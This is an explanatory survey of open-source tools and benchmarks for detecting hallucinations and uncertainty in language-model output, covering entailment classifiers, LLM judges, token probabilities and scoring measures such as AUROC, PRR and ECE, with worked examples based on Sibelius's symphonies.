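# Open-source tools and benchmarks for detecting hallucinations and uncertainty in language models

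## What these tools predict and how they are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. This procedure does not check the text against the facts, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Researchers call such false output a hallucination, and hallucination detection is the task of finding it after the model has answered. Several research groups have released open-source libraries of methods that score how likely an answer is to be true or false.

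Researchers from different backgrounds call these methods uncertainty estimators, hallucination detectors, fact-checkers or truth methods. The term truthfulness predictor, or simply detector, covers them all. The generator is the language model that wrote the answer. A detector is often a language model too, and sometimes it is the generator itself.

### Inputs and scores

TriviaQA, a widely used set of quiz questions, includes the question of how many symphonies Jean Sibelius composed. The reference answer is seven. Suppose a generator answers "eight". A detector receives the question and this answer, and returns a number. Some detectors also receive a document, such as an encyclopedia article on Sibelius. Researchers withhold the reference answer from the detector and use it only afterwards, to label the generator's answer right or wrong and then check the detector's number against that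 label.

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 30 detectors built on this pattern. Each detector runs after the generator has finished and does not change the answer. It takes what it needs from the generation step, such as the answer's tokens and the model itself, and returns one number, the "truth value".

Detectors differ in the scale and direction of their scores. A truth value rises with the chance that the answer is true, while an uncertainty score rises with the chance that it is wrong. Suppose the generator gave the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. One detector reports 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 as its uncertainty, and another reports the natural logarithm of 0.36, about −1.02, as its confidence. The first score always lies between 0 and 1 and the second has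 no lower limit, but both detectors would rank any set of answers in the same order from safest to riskiest.

Some scores depend only on the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a score U(x, y), for a question x and an answer y, from a score U(x), for the question alone. U(x) measures how unreliable the generator is on that question in general, so the answers "seven" and "eight" to the same question would receive the same score.

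Long answers are also harder to score because they mix true and false statements. Yaldiz and colleagues give the example of a short biography of the actor Andrew Shue, written by the open model LLaMA-3-8B. Their library splits the biography into 25 claims, each a self-contained factual statement. The claim that Shue is an American actor is true, but the claim that he played Andrew Clark in *The Breakfast Club* is false (Emilio Estevez did). A single score for the whole biography would hide this difference, so the library scores each claim separately. Errors can also be marked as spans, or stretches of text. In *FaithBench*, by Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), human annotators marked the faulty spans in machine-written summaries.

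### Factuality and faithfulness

An answer is factual if it agrees with the facts of the world. It is faithful, or grounded, if it is supported by the text the generator was supposed to follow, whether or not that text is true. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that reads "water is odorless" is true but not supported by the passage, while "water has a smell" is fully supported but false.

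Whether faithfulness to a source or factual accuracy matters more depends on the task. A lawyer who orders a summary of a contract wants it to follow the contract, including any mistakes, while a quiz player wants true answers. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a suite of safety and security tests for language models. One of them, FaithEval, has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. Some of the contexts are counterfactual, and a model passes on those only if it follows the false premise, so a perfect factuality detector would flag the passing answers as errors.

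*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two criteria formally, using R for the reference text and splitting the answer into claims.

- Under the faithfulness criterion, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support at least one claim.
- Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts R, or if at least one claim is a specific, checkable statement that is false.

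For the Sibelius question, where R is just "seven", both criteria accept "seven" and reject "eight". Both also reject "seven, the last of them finished in 1950", because the date is false. They disagree on "seven, the last of them finished in 1924". The date is correct, but the one-word reference does not contain it, so the faithfulness criterion marks an entirely true answer as a hallucination. A benchmark intended to test factuality can mislabel answers in this way if it grades them against short references, and it then penalizes detectors that judge those answers correctly.

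Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) records that some took "fact" to mean world knowledge, while others took it to mean the source text, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. The survey chose world knowledge. Three years later, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still found several overlapping schemes in use. Papers also define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently, so two results on "extrinsic hallucination" may concern different errors. Bao and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the passage and extrinsic if it adds a false detail that the passage never mentions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) would call that added detail intrinsic, because the supplied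 context does not support it, and keeps "extrinsic" for claims unsupported by what the model should have learned during training.

### Access to the generator

Many detectors need more than the generator's text, and not every user can get it. Black-box access provides only the written output. Grey-box access adds the probabilities that the generator assigned to its tokens. White-box access also adds the generator's internal states, which include hidden states (lists of numbers that the model's layers compute for each token) and attention weights (which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones).

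Which detectors can run depends on how much access the user has to the model. Yaldiz and colleagues compared 16 methods on two generators, LLaMA-3-8B, whose weights anyone can download, and GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI offers only as an online service. Three of the methods need internal states, so they have no result for GPT-4o-mini. Open weights also make it possible to compute token probabilities for answers saved as plain text. Agnimo and colleagues did this for an existing dataset by teacher forcing. They ran each question and stored answer back through the model that had written the answer, and read off the probability of each token in turn.

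*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024), which uses an open-source library of uncertainty methods, has two levels of access instead of three and counts token probabilities as white-box access. Agnimo and colleagues do the same. As a result, semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, is grey-box in Kang and colleagues' classification but white-box in Vashurin and colleagues'.

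Papers classify the method P(True) even less consistently. It prompts the generator to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "True" as the score. Yaldiz and colleagues list it as grey-box, Kang and colleagues as black-box, and Vashurin and colleagues as white-box, with a separate black-box variant. Grey-box fits because the method reads a token probability. P(True) and several other methods that use token probabilities ran on GPT-4o-mini without trouble, but a user who took "white-box" to mean "needs the model's weights" would have ruled them out.

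### Ranking: AUROC and PRR

A detector can sort answers, so that a person reviews the doubtful ones first or a system withholds them. It can also give a probability that a reader takes literally. Sorting depends only on the order of the scores, but a probability must also be calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers.

Five answers are enough to show how researchers measure both.

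| Answer | Uncertainty score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | right |
| B | 0.2 | wrong |
| C | 0.4 | right |
| D | 0.6 | wrong |
| E | 0.8 | wrong |

The most common measure of how well a detector ranks wrong answers above right ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged as the threshold for flagging changes. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, three wrong answers and two right ones make six pairs. If wrong answer B scores lower than right answer C but the other five pairs are in the correct order, AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

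The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is based on discarding doubtful answers. An evaluator drops the answer with the highest uncertainty, computes the accuracy of the rest, and repeats this with the next most uncertain answer. The evaluator then compares these accuracies with those from a perfect ordering, which discards all the wrong answers first, and from a random ordering, whose expected accuracy stays at 0.4.

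| Answers kept | Detector | Perfect ordering | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.400 |

PRR is the detector's gain over random divided by the perfect ordering's gain over random:

PRR = (0.613 − 0.400) / (0.713 − 0.400) = 0.68

The detector achieves 68% of the possible improvement. Published studies replace the averages with areas under curves, computed over hundreds or thousands of answers. PRR falls below 0 when a detector does worse than random, although Kang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. In experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues, a score based on attention weights had a PRR of −0.024 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

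AUROC and PRR weight ranking mistakes differently. Suppose a detector ranks the five answers, from most to least trusted, as wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong. Two of the six pairs are out of order, so AUROC is 0.67. The order right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong also has two pairs out of order and the same AUROC, but PRR is 0.04 for the first order and 0.47 for the second. PRR is much lower for the first order because a wrong answer in the most trusted position lowers accuracy at every retention level.

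AUROC and PRR can rank methods differently in real comparisons too. On TriviaQA with LLaMA-3-8B, Yaldiz and colleagues tested SelfDetection, which rephrases the question and looks for disagreement among the answers, and MARS, which weights token probabilities by how much each token contributes to the answer. SelfDetection had the higher AUROC (0.780 against 0.763), but MARS had the higher PRR (0.635 against 0.590).

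PRR has another advantage in tasks such as translation and summarisation, where quality comes in degrees, because it can use graded quality scores directly. AUROC needs every answer to be either right or wrong, so researchers have to pick a threshold that splits the scores into two groups. Vashurin and colleagues object that the choice of threshold has been arbitrary and makes results from different papers incomparable. They adopted PRR as their main measure for whole answers, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a later comparison of uncertainty methods run through LM-Polygraph, also uses it as the main measure.

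Other papers set a threshold on the detector's score and report how well the yes-or-no decisions match the labels. Bao and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers let through. In the five-answer example, flagging everything above 0.5 catches two of the three wrong answers and lets both right ones through, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also flags C, a right answer, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.58 even though the detector's scores are the same. A detector with a poorly chosen threshold can therefore score lower than a weaker detector with a good one, which is why Kang and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues prefer AUROC and PRR for comparisons.

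### Calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, ECE. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

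Read the five uncertainty scores as confidences by subtracting each from 1, which gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Use two bins, split at 0.5. The upper bin holds three answers with an average confidence of 0.77, of which 67% are right, a gap of 0.10. The lower bin holds two answers with an average confidence of 0.30, and neither is right, a gap of 0.30. ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18. (Five answers are far too few for a serious estimate, and with real data the number also depends on the choice of bins.)

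Dividing every uncertainty score by ten doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC is still 0.83 and PRR still 0.68. But the confidences now run from 0.92 to 0.99 and average 0.96, while only 40% of the answers are right, so ECE rises to 0.56. A reader who took these confidences literally would trust nearly every answer. Conversely, a detector that reports a confidence of 0.4 for every answer in this set has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, but it doesn't help decide which answers to discard.

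Some of the libraries use "calibration" more loosely. Yaldiz and colleagues apply it to any mapping of raw scores onto the interval from 0 to 1, including min-max scaling, which sends the lowest observed score to 0 and the highest to 1. Such a mapping makes scores look like probabilities without making them accurate. Vashurin and colleagues call this normalisation and reserve "calibration" for confidences that match the expected quality of the output. They fit their calibration on held-out answers of known quality. One version sorts those answers into bins by raw score and reports the average quality in each bin, which can disturb the original ranking. Another preserves the ranking by fitting a curve that only rises or only falls (isotonic regression).

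They judge the outcome by the mean squared error between confidence and quality, which is similar to ECE but not interchangeable with it. In the example, the detector that always reports 0.4 has an ECE of 0 but a mean squared error of 0.24, because squared error also penalizes a detector for failing to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Three views of what reveals an error

All these measures apply to any detector that returns a graded score, however it computes that score. The detection methods are based on different assumptions about where signs of an error appear.

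One view is that errors can be detected by comparing an answer with outside evidence. A document-grounded check tests whether a text, supplied by the user or found by a search engine, supports the answer. This tests faithfulness directly, but it tests factuality only as far as the text is true and complete. Given the passage about water, even a flawless check would mark the false sentence as supported. Vashurin and colleagues add that knowledge bases are generally incomplete and that nobody can build an external checker for every possible task.

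Uncertainty-based tools treat the generator's own uncertainty as a sign of error, so they don't need a reference document. Kang and colleagues sort the possible signals into token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, internal states, and the generator's assessment of its own answer. The method works to the extent that the generator is uncertain when it is wrong, so it would miss a falsehood that the generator learned thoroughly in training.

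The remaining view is that errors leave patterns that a second, smaller model can learn from labelled answers. SAPLMA, for instance, is a trained probe, a small classifier that uses the generator's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. Such a detector learns to predict whatever property its labels record, such as faithfulness, and any mistakes in the labels are included in its training. Kang and colleagues say these methods perform well but warn that good labels are hard to obtain and that a detector trained in one domain may not transfer to another. They also classify SAPLMA as an uncertainty method, along with LARS, a small trained model that combines the question, the answer and the generator's token probabilities into one score.

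## Checking an answer against outside evidence

Checking an answer against evidence means accepting a claim if a source supports it, however confident the model was in it. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a claim passes if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. It fails if the document contradicts it or gives no way to verify it.

The argument for checking answers against outside evidence is that neither fluency nor confidence counts as evidence. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) write in *GauntletScore* that well-organised prose used to suggest that someone had done the work, but language models now produce it without the work. At their own company, an AI-drafted message credited an attorney with an appellate decision that he had written about but never litigated. The sentence read naturally, and nobody checked it before the message went out. They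 also describe a federal case in which a law firm's AI tool supplied nine citations, eight of them fictitious. Looking up the cases would have exposed this, whatever probabilities the model had given its tokens. A reviewer can also repeat this kind of check by opening the source.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and the generator answers from them. The answers still need checking because the generator can add things that the documents don't contain. Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard of how often models do this when they summarise a text. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

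One example can illustrate the different kinds of check. Suppose the document reads: "Jean Sibelius composed seven symphonies. He completed the tone poem *Tapiola* in 1926." The generator answers: "Sibelius composed seven symphonies and finished the last one in 1926." The number of symphonies is right, but 1926 is the year he completed *Tapiola*. He finished his last symphony in 1924.

### Entailment classifiers

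A text entails a claim if the claim follows from it. An entailment classifier takes a document and a claim and scores how well the document supports the claim. AlignScore, MiniCheck and Vectara's open model HHEM work this way. They need only text, so they can check answers from any language model.

*MiniCheck* (2024) writes the classifier as M(D, c), for a document D and a claim c. A score above a threshold, usually 0.5, means "supported". If there are several documents, the claim gets the highest score that any one of them gives it:

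score(c) = max over j of M(D_j, c)

A good classifier gives the Sibelius answer a low score because the document supports only half of the sentence. The score doesn't show which half is unsupported.

*MiniCheck* reports that classifiers of this kind used to make two sorts of mistake. They overlooked one of several facts in a sentence, and they failed to combine information from different sentences of the document. Collecting enough real errors to correct this through training would have been expensive, so MiniCheck used training examples written by language models. One of its two methods for producing them starts from a claim, such as "Sibelius composed seven symphonies and died in Järvenpää", and builds documents around it.

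1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, here the number of symphonies and the place of death.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. For the place of death, these could be "Sibelius died at his home, Ainola" and "Ainola is in Järvenpää".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences. The document and the claim form a "supported" example.
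4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. Without the location of Ainola, the text no longer supports the place of death, so this pair becomes an "unsupported" example. The developers keep it only if GPT-4 confirms that the fact doesn't follow from the other half of its sentence pair and the remaining facts.
5. The developers merge subsets of the facts into shorter claims and pair them with every document. The document without Ainola's location still supports "Sibelius composed seven symphonies", but not the full claim.

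After the last step, the same claim appears with documents that support it and with near-identical documents that don't. A model can't tell the two kinds of document apart by topic or wording, so it has to check every fact.

The other method uses real documents, so that the training texts more closely resemble the ones the classifier will check in use. The developers split a human-written document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarised each chunk in a sentence. They then removed one sentence at a time from each chunk and tested which facts in its summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two chunks, which cover the same subject but may not support the details.

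The two methods produced about 14,000 training examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, and trained MiniCheck, a model with 770 million parameters. In 2024, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% across ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

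AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples, so the quantity of data doesn't explain MiniCheck's lead. Model size explains part of it, since AlignScore has only 355 million parameters. But further training on MiniCheck's 14,000 synthetic examples raised AlignScore's accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7% with no change in size.

Bespoke Labs later released a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters and reported that it scored 77.4% on an enlarged version of the same benchmark, against 71.8% for Vectara's HHEM 2.1. The HHEM figure comes from a competitor, but Vectara's own researchers have also observed limitations in detectors of this type. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues explain that HHEM has supplied the hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard since 2023, and that these limitations led them to develop FaithJudge, which uses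 an LLM judge.

### Marking the unsupported words

A token classifier labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, instead of giving the whole claim one score. In the Sibelius answer, it should mark only "1926" as unsupported. LettuceDetect is the best-known open-source example. Its developers trained it on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported spans by hand.

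Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) describe this training in *Beyond Document Grounding*. The model reads the context, the user's request and the answer as one sequence, but the training objective counts only the answer's tokens, each labelled supported or unsupported. The model therefore learns to use the context as evidence without learning to classify it. According to *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), LettuceDetect supports seven languages, and the benchmark project trained new versions for Icelandic and Danish on synthetic errors.

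Marked spans are useful when a small error does a lot of damage. One invented method name can break an otherwise correct program. To test this, Kovács and colleagues built 74,285 examples from code, the output of developer tools and structured documents. They had a language model propose small replacements in correct answers and then applied them with a program, so they knew exactly which characters were wrong.

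The detectors were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged material that is wrong) with recall (the share of wrong material that is flagged). On the code examples, the older LettuceDetect reached an F1 of only 0.17, and the best LLM judge tested without special training reached 0.22. The new detector, with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.60. It lists the unsupported strings instead of classifying tokens, and a program then finds those strings in the answer. Part of its lead may come from being trained on examples made by the same editing procedure as the test examples. But it also did well on RAGTruth's human-marked answers, scoring 81.8% F1 at deciding whether an answer contains any unsupported span.

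### LLM judges that rule on each statement

RAGAS, an open-source library for evaluating RAG systems, hands the whole check to a general language model. The judge first splits the answer into statements and then decides for each one whether the context supports it. The faithfulness score is the share of statements that pass:

faithfulness = number of supported statements / total number of statements

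The Sibelius answer contains two statements.

| Statement | What the document contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sibelius composed seven symphonies. | The same statement | supported |
| Sibelius finished his last symphony in 1926. | 1926 as the date of *Tapiola*, no date for any symphony | unsupported |

Faithfulness is 1/2, or 0.5. If the generator had written 1924, the second statement would be true, but the score would still be 0.5 because the document wouldn't support it.

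The score depends on how the judge splits the sentence and on its rule for rejecting statements. If it turned the second half into "Sibelius finished a work in 1926", the document would support both statements and the score would rise to 1 despite the error in the answer. If it rejected only statements the document contradicts, it would accept either 1926 or 1924, because the document gives no date for any symphony. The score is also an average, so an answer with 19 supported statements and one dangerous invention gets 0.95.

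*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov et al., 2026) compares the open-source toolkits and finds that RAGAS, DeepEval and TruLens all rely mainly on LLM judges. At best, these tools give verdicts on statements, without marking the exact characters at fault. None of them includes uncertainty methods or trained probes.

Guardrails AI wraps a model in validators, which are checks that can reject or repair an output before it reaches the user. Besides hallucination, these validators test for incorrect format, toxic language and personal data. Yaldiz and colleagues describe the library as focused solely on document-grounded verification, which is too narrow for the library as a whole but may still fit the validators that deal with hallucination.

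#### Does splitting help?

Splitting an answer into claims shows a user where the error is, but it does little to improve the checker's accuracy. *MiniCheck* compared checking each sentence whole with splitting it into atomic facts and rejecting the sentence if any fact failed. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered the score of the largest MiniCheck model in the paper by 1.4. Si and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with ten newer and older checkers, and no score changed by more than half a point.

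Splitting sentences into separate facts raises the cost of checking, because a sentence in these datasets typically contains two to four facts and each one needs its own check. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that verifying a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it. Splitting may still be necessary when a system has to search for evidence, because a query about one fact is more likely to find the right page than a query about four.

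Each statement also has to make sense without the sentences around it. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and asked a language model which could be verified as written. They discarded about 42% at this stage. One rejected claim was "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. But rewriting such sentences to stand alone did not improve accuracy in *MiniCheck*'s tests, possibly because the document used as evidence often makes clear what the sentence is about.

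#### Judges trained for the task

Using a general model to judge answers is expensive, so several groups have trained smaller models for the task. Lynx, which Patronus AI released in 2024, takes a question, a document and an answer, writes out its reasoning, and returns pass or fail.

*ThinknCheck* (2026) tested how much reasoning before a verdict improves accuracy. A 1-billion-parameter model trained to reason first reached 78.1% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, slightly above the 77.4% of MiniCheck, which has 7 billion parameters. The same model reached only 57.5% when trained on verdicts without reasoning. Asking the untrained model to think step by step lowered its accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%. On scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, the model trained to reason reached 64.7%, while MiniCheck reached 50.0%, which is no better than guessing.

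Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model, to explain its verdicts to users. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, wrote the training explanations. The researchers discarded an example if its verdict disagreed with the dataset's label, or if its explanation didn't raise the probability that the model they were about to train gave to the correct label. They also filtered the examples for variety. In a later stage of training, FaithLens earned one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led a weaker model to the correct verdict. The second reward encourages explanations that help a reader, but it doesn't guarantee that they describe how FaithLens reached its decision.

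On a cleaned collection of 12 datasets, FaithLens had a macro-F1 of 86.4%, which is the average of its F1 for supported claims and its F1 for unsupported ones. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1%, MiniCheck 80.7% and AlignScore 75.6%. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

### Checkers that search for their own evidence

All of these methods need a document to check the answer against. When a model answers a quiz question or writes a biography from memory, none is supplied, so the checker has to find evidence itself.

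FActScore, published in 2023, splits machine-written biographies into atomic facts and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. *MiniCheck* reports that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing each one with five passages takes 130 to 205 entailment checks.

SAFE checks answers against Google results instead of a fixed encyclopedia. A language model splits the answer into claims, writes search queries for each one, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. FacTool follows similar steps but also uses other tools where they suit the task, such as running a program to check generated code.

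For the Sibelius answer, a good search would find the true date, 1924. The checker could then reject 1926 as false and accept an answer that gave 1924. Search turns a test of faithfulness to one document into something closer to a test of factuality.

The extra evidence doesn't guarantee better detection. On TriviaQA, Yaldiz and colleagues compared a Google-based check modelled on FacTool with other methods, including semantic entropy, which consults no outside source. The Google-based check had an AUROC of 0.672 on answers from LLaMA-3-8B and 0.779 on answers from GPT-4o-mini, while semantic entropy reached 0.799 and 0.813 on the same answers. These results cover one implementation and one set of quiz questions, so they don't establish whether search is worthwhile in general.

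A search-based checker can fail by extracting the wrong claim, writing a poor query, relying on an unreliable page or misinterpreting sound evidence. If a benchmark records only whether the final verdict was correct, developers can't tell which step to fix. *Factcheck-Bench* (2024) therefore includes labels for the intermediate steps as well as the final verdict, and it covers claims, sentences and whole documents.

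### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

Researchers test most document-grounded checks on RAGTruth or LLM-AggreFact. Both contain real model output with human labels.

RAGTruth has about 18,000 answers from six language models. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes RAGTruth's three tasks: answering questions from retrieved passages, summarising news articles and turning structured data from the review site Yelp into text. Human annotators sorted the errors into four types: evident or subtle conflict with the source, and evident or subtle baseless information. The six models are from 2023 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several LLaMA models, so their errors may differ from those of current models.

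*CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as, to its authors' knowledge, the only public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans precise enough to test detectors token by token. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that RAGTruth has no official development set, so teams that need one to choose settings must set aside part of the training data.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that the original annotators also missed a substantial number of hallucinations. When a detector is scored on the original labels, finding one of these counts as a false alarm. The paper uses RAGTruth++, in which new annotators re-annotated 408 of the test examples.

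LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets, including RAGTruth. Each example is a document, a claim and a human verdict on whether the document supports the claim. The claims come from news summaries, summaries of meetings and interviews, answers to search queries, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations. The test set has 29,320 claims, 16,371 of them from RAGTruth. The leaderboard score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracy on each dataset. WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset, has only 358 claims but counts as much as RAGTruth, so one WiCE claim affects the score about as much as 46 RAGTruth claims.

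Hobbs and Hinson list the leading systems as of 15 November 2026 and the result for their own product, GauntletScore. All the other systems in the table are "decision models", which answer a typed question with probabilities instead of text. AggreFact-CNN contains summaries of news articles, and ExpertQA contains answers to questions written by experts.

| System | Parameters | Average | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
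|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | combines three models | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | not given | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra | not given | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 |

The top scores are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes every other average in the table. Its position also depends on one dataset, AggreFact-CNN. Over the other ten, it averages 79.8 and nimble-v4-max leads with 80.6.

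GauntletScore asks several models about each part of a claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0, while its strongest model scored 79.6 alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no clear evidence that GauntletScore is more accurate than that model. It does record the evidence behind each verdict.

An average near 79 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. Hobbs and Hinson report that two of the three readers each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones, missing the other third. False alarms become a problem when errors are rare. If 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a checker with these rates catches 67 of them but also flags 99 of the 900 supported claims, so only 40% of its 166 flags are correct.

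Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck led in 2024 with 77.4, about two points below the best result as of November 2026. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. Seo and colleagues checked a balanced sample of 1,749 claims, most of them from LLM-AggreFact, and judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous.

ExpertQA shows the problem most clearly, since all the systems in the table score about 60 on it and guessing gives 50. Seo and colleagues checked 50 ExpertQA claims labeled "unsupported" and 50 labeled "supported". After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous cases, only 29 unsupported claims remained. When Si and colleagues used Seo and colleagues' cleaned data, FaithLens scored 79.6 on ExpertQA and GPT-5.2 scored 82.6. These scores are macro-F1 instead of balanced accuracy, so the size of the gain is approximate, but it is much larger than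 any difference between the leaders on the original data.

The scores are higher on RAGTruth alone. The systems in the table reach a balanced accuracy of 87% to 90.5%. Parchiev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on RAGTruth, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 on the dataset's three tasks.

### Where evidence checks fail

LLM-AggreFact supplies a document with every claim, so it tests only the last step of a fact-check. Hobbs and Hinson had to switch off the parts of GauntletScore that search the web and weigh sources before they could run the test. In ordinary use, those parts determine what the checker reads. If several websites repeat the same mistake, a checker that treats them as independent sources will rate it as more likely to be true. GauntletScore is designed to count evidence with a common origin only once.

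Documents are often incomplete. For 38% of the ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues found, the main cause was missing or indirect information in the document. For example, the document may give only a person's surname while the claim gives the full name. A strict reader rejects this claim and a lenient one accepts it, so a detector's measured accuracy depends partly on how strict the labelers were.

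Some claims need evidence from more than one document. Suppose one document states that Sibelius's last symphony was his Seventh, and another that he finished the Seventh in 1924. Together they support the claim that he finished his last symphony in 1924, but neither does alone. MiniCheck takes the highest score from any single document, so it would reject this claim. Its developers suggest joining the documents into one text, though they didn't need to do this for the datasets they studied.

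Joining documents doesn't enable a classifier to reason across them. On HoVer, a dataset of claims that require several steps of reasoning, Si and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 74.9 for MiniCheck and 82.9 for both FaithLens and GPT-5.2. Seo and colleagues also found MiniCheck weak on such claims and improved a small checker by adding synthetic multi-step examples to its training data.

Joining documents also makes the context longer, which itself causes errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on TRIVIA+, a new RAG benchmark with long contexts. F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. RAGTruth's contexts are too short to reveal this drop, so a good result there is weak evidence that a detector will handle a long contract or a whole case file well.

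Finally, a statement can be true without support from the document. Seo and colleagues describe a news summary in which a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, but the article didn't say so, and an annotator who didn't know this could reasonably mark the claim as unsupported. A checker that uses general knowledge correctly accepts such claims but may lose points for doing so on a faithfulness benchmark. If a checker uses only the document, it gives the Sibelius answer the same score whether the date is true or false, and it would need another source to tell the two dates apart.

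## Reading uncertainty from the model that wrote the answer

Most questions people ask a language model come without a document to check the answer against, and searching for one takes time and may turn up an unreliable page. Uncertainty methods avoid this search by using only the model that wrote the answer and its output. They work because a model that lacks a fact tends to spread its probability over several answers. For example, a model that learned the date of Sibelius's last symphony from many texts gives nearly all the probability to 1924, so its repeated answers agree. If it never learned the date, it divides the probability among several years, and its answers vary.

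Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) add in *UQLM* that a document-grounded check can approve an answer that only copies the prompt's phrasing. The uncertainty view also has some direct support, since semantic entropy beat the Google-based check when Yaldiz and colleagues tested both on TriviaQA.

But a model can spread probability over several continuations for reasons unrelated to truth. Vashurin and colleagues note that it may be uncertain about the facts, about the wording, or about which piece of information to give next. For example, "He wrote seven" and "Sibelius composed seven" may be equally likely, but this uncertainty about wording doesn't make the number more doubtful. Many of the methods in this section try to separate uncertainty about facts from the other kinds.

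### Token probabilities

The simplest score uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

P(y | x) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_L

Here x is the question, y is the answer and L is the number of tokens in the answer. The uncertainty score is 1 − P(y | x), which Vashurin and colleagues call maximum sequence probability (MSP). For the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.64.

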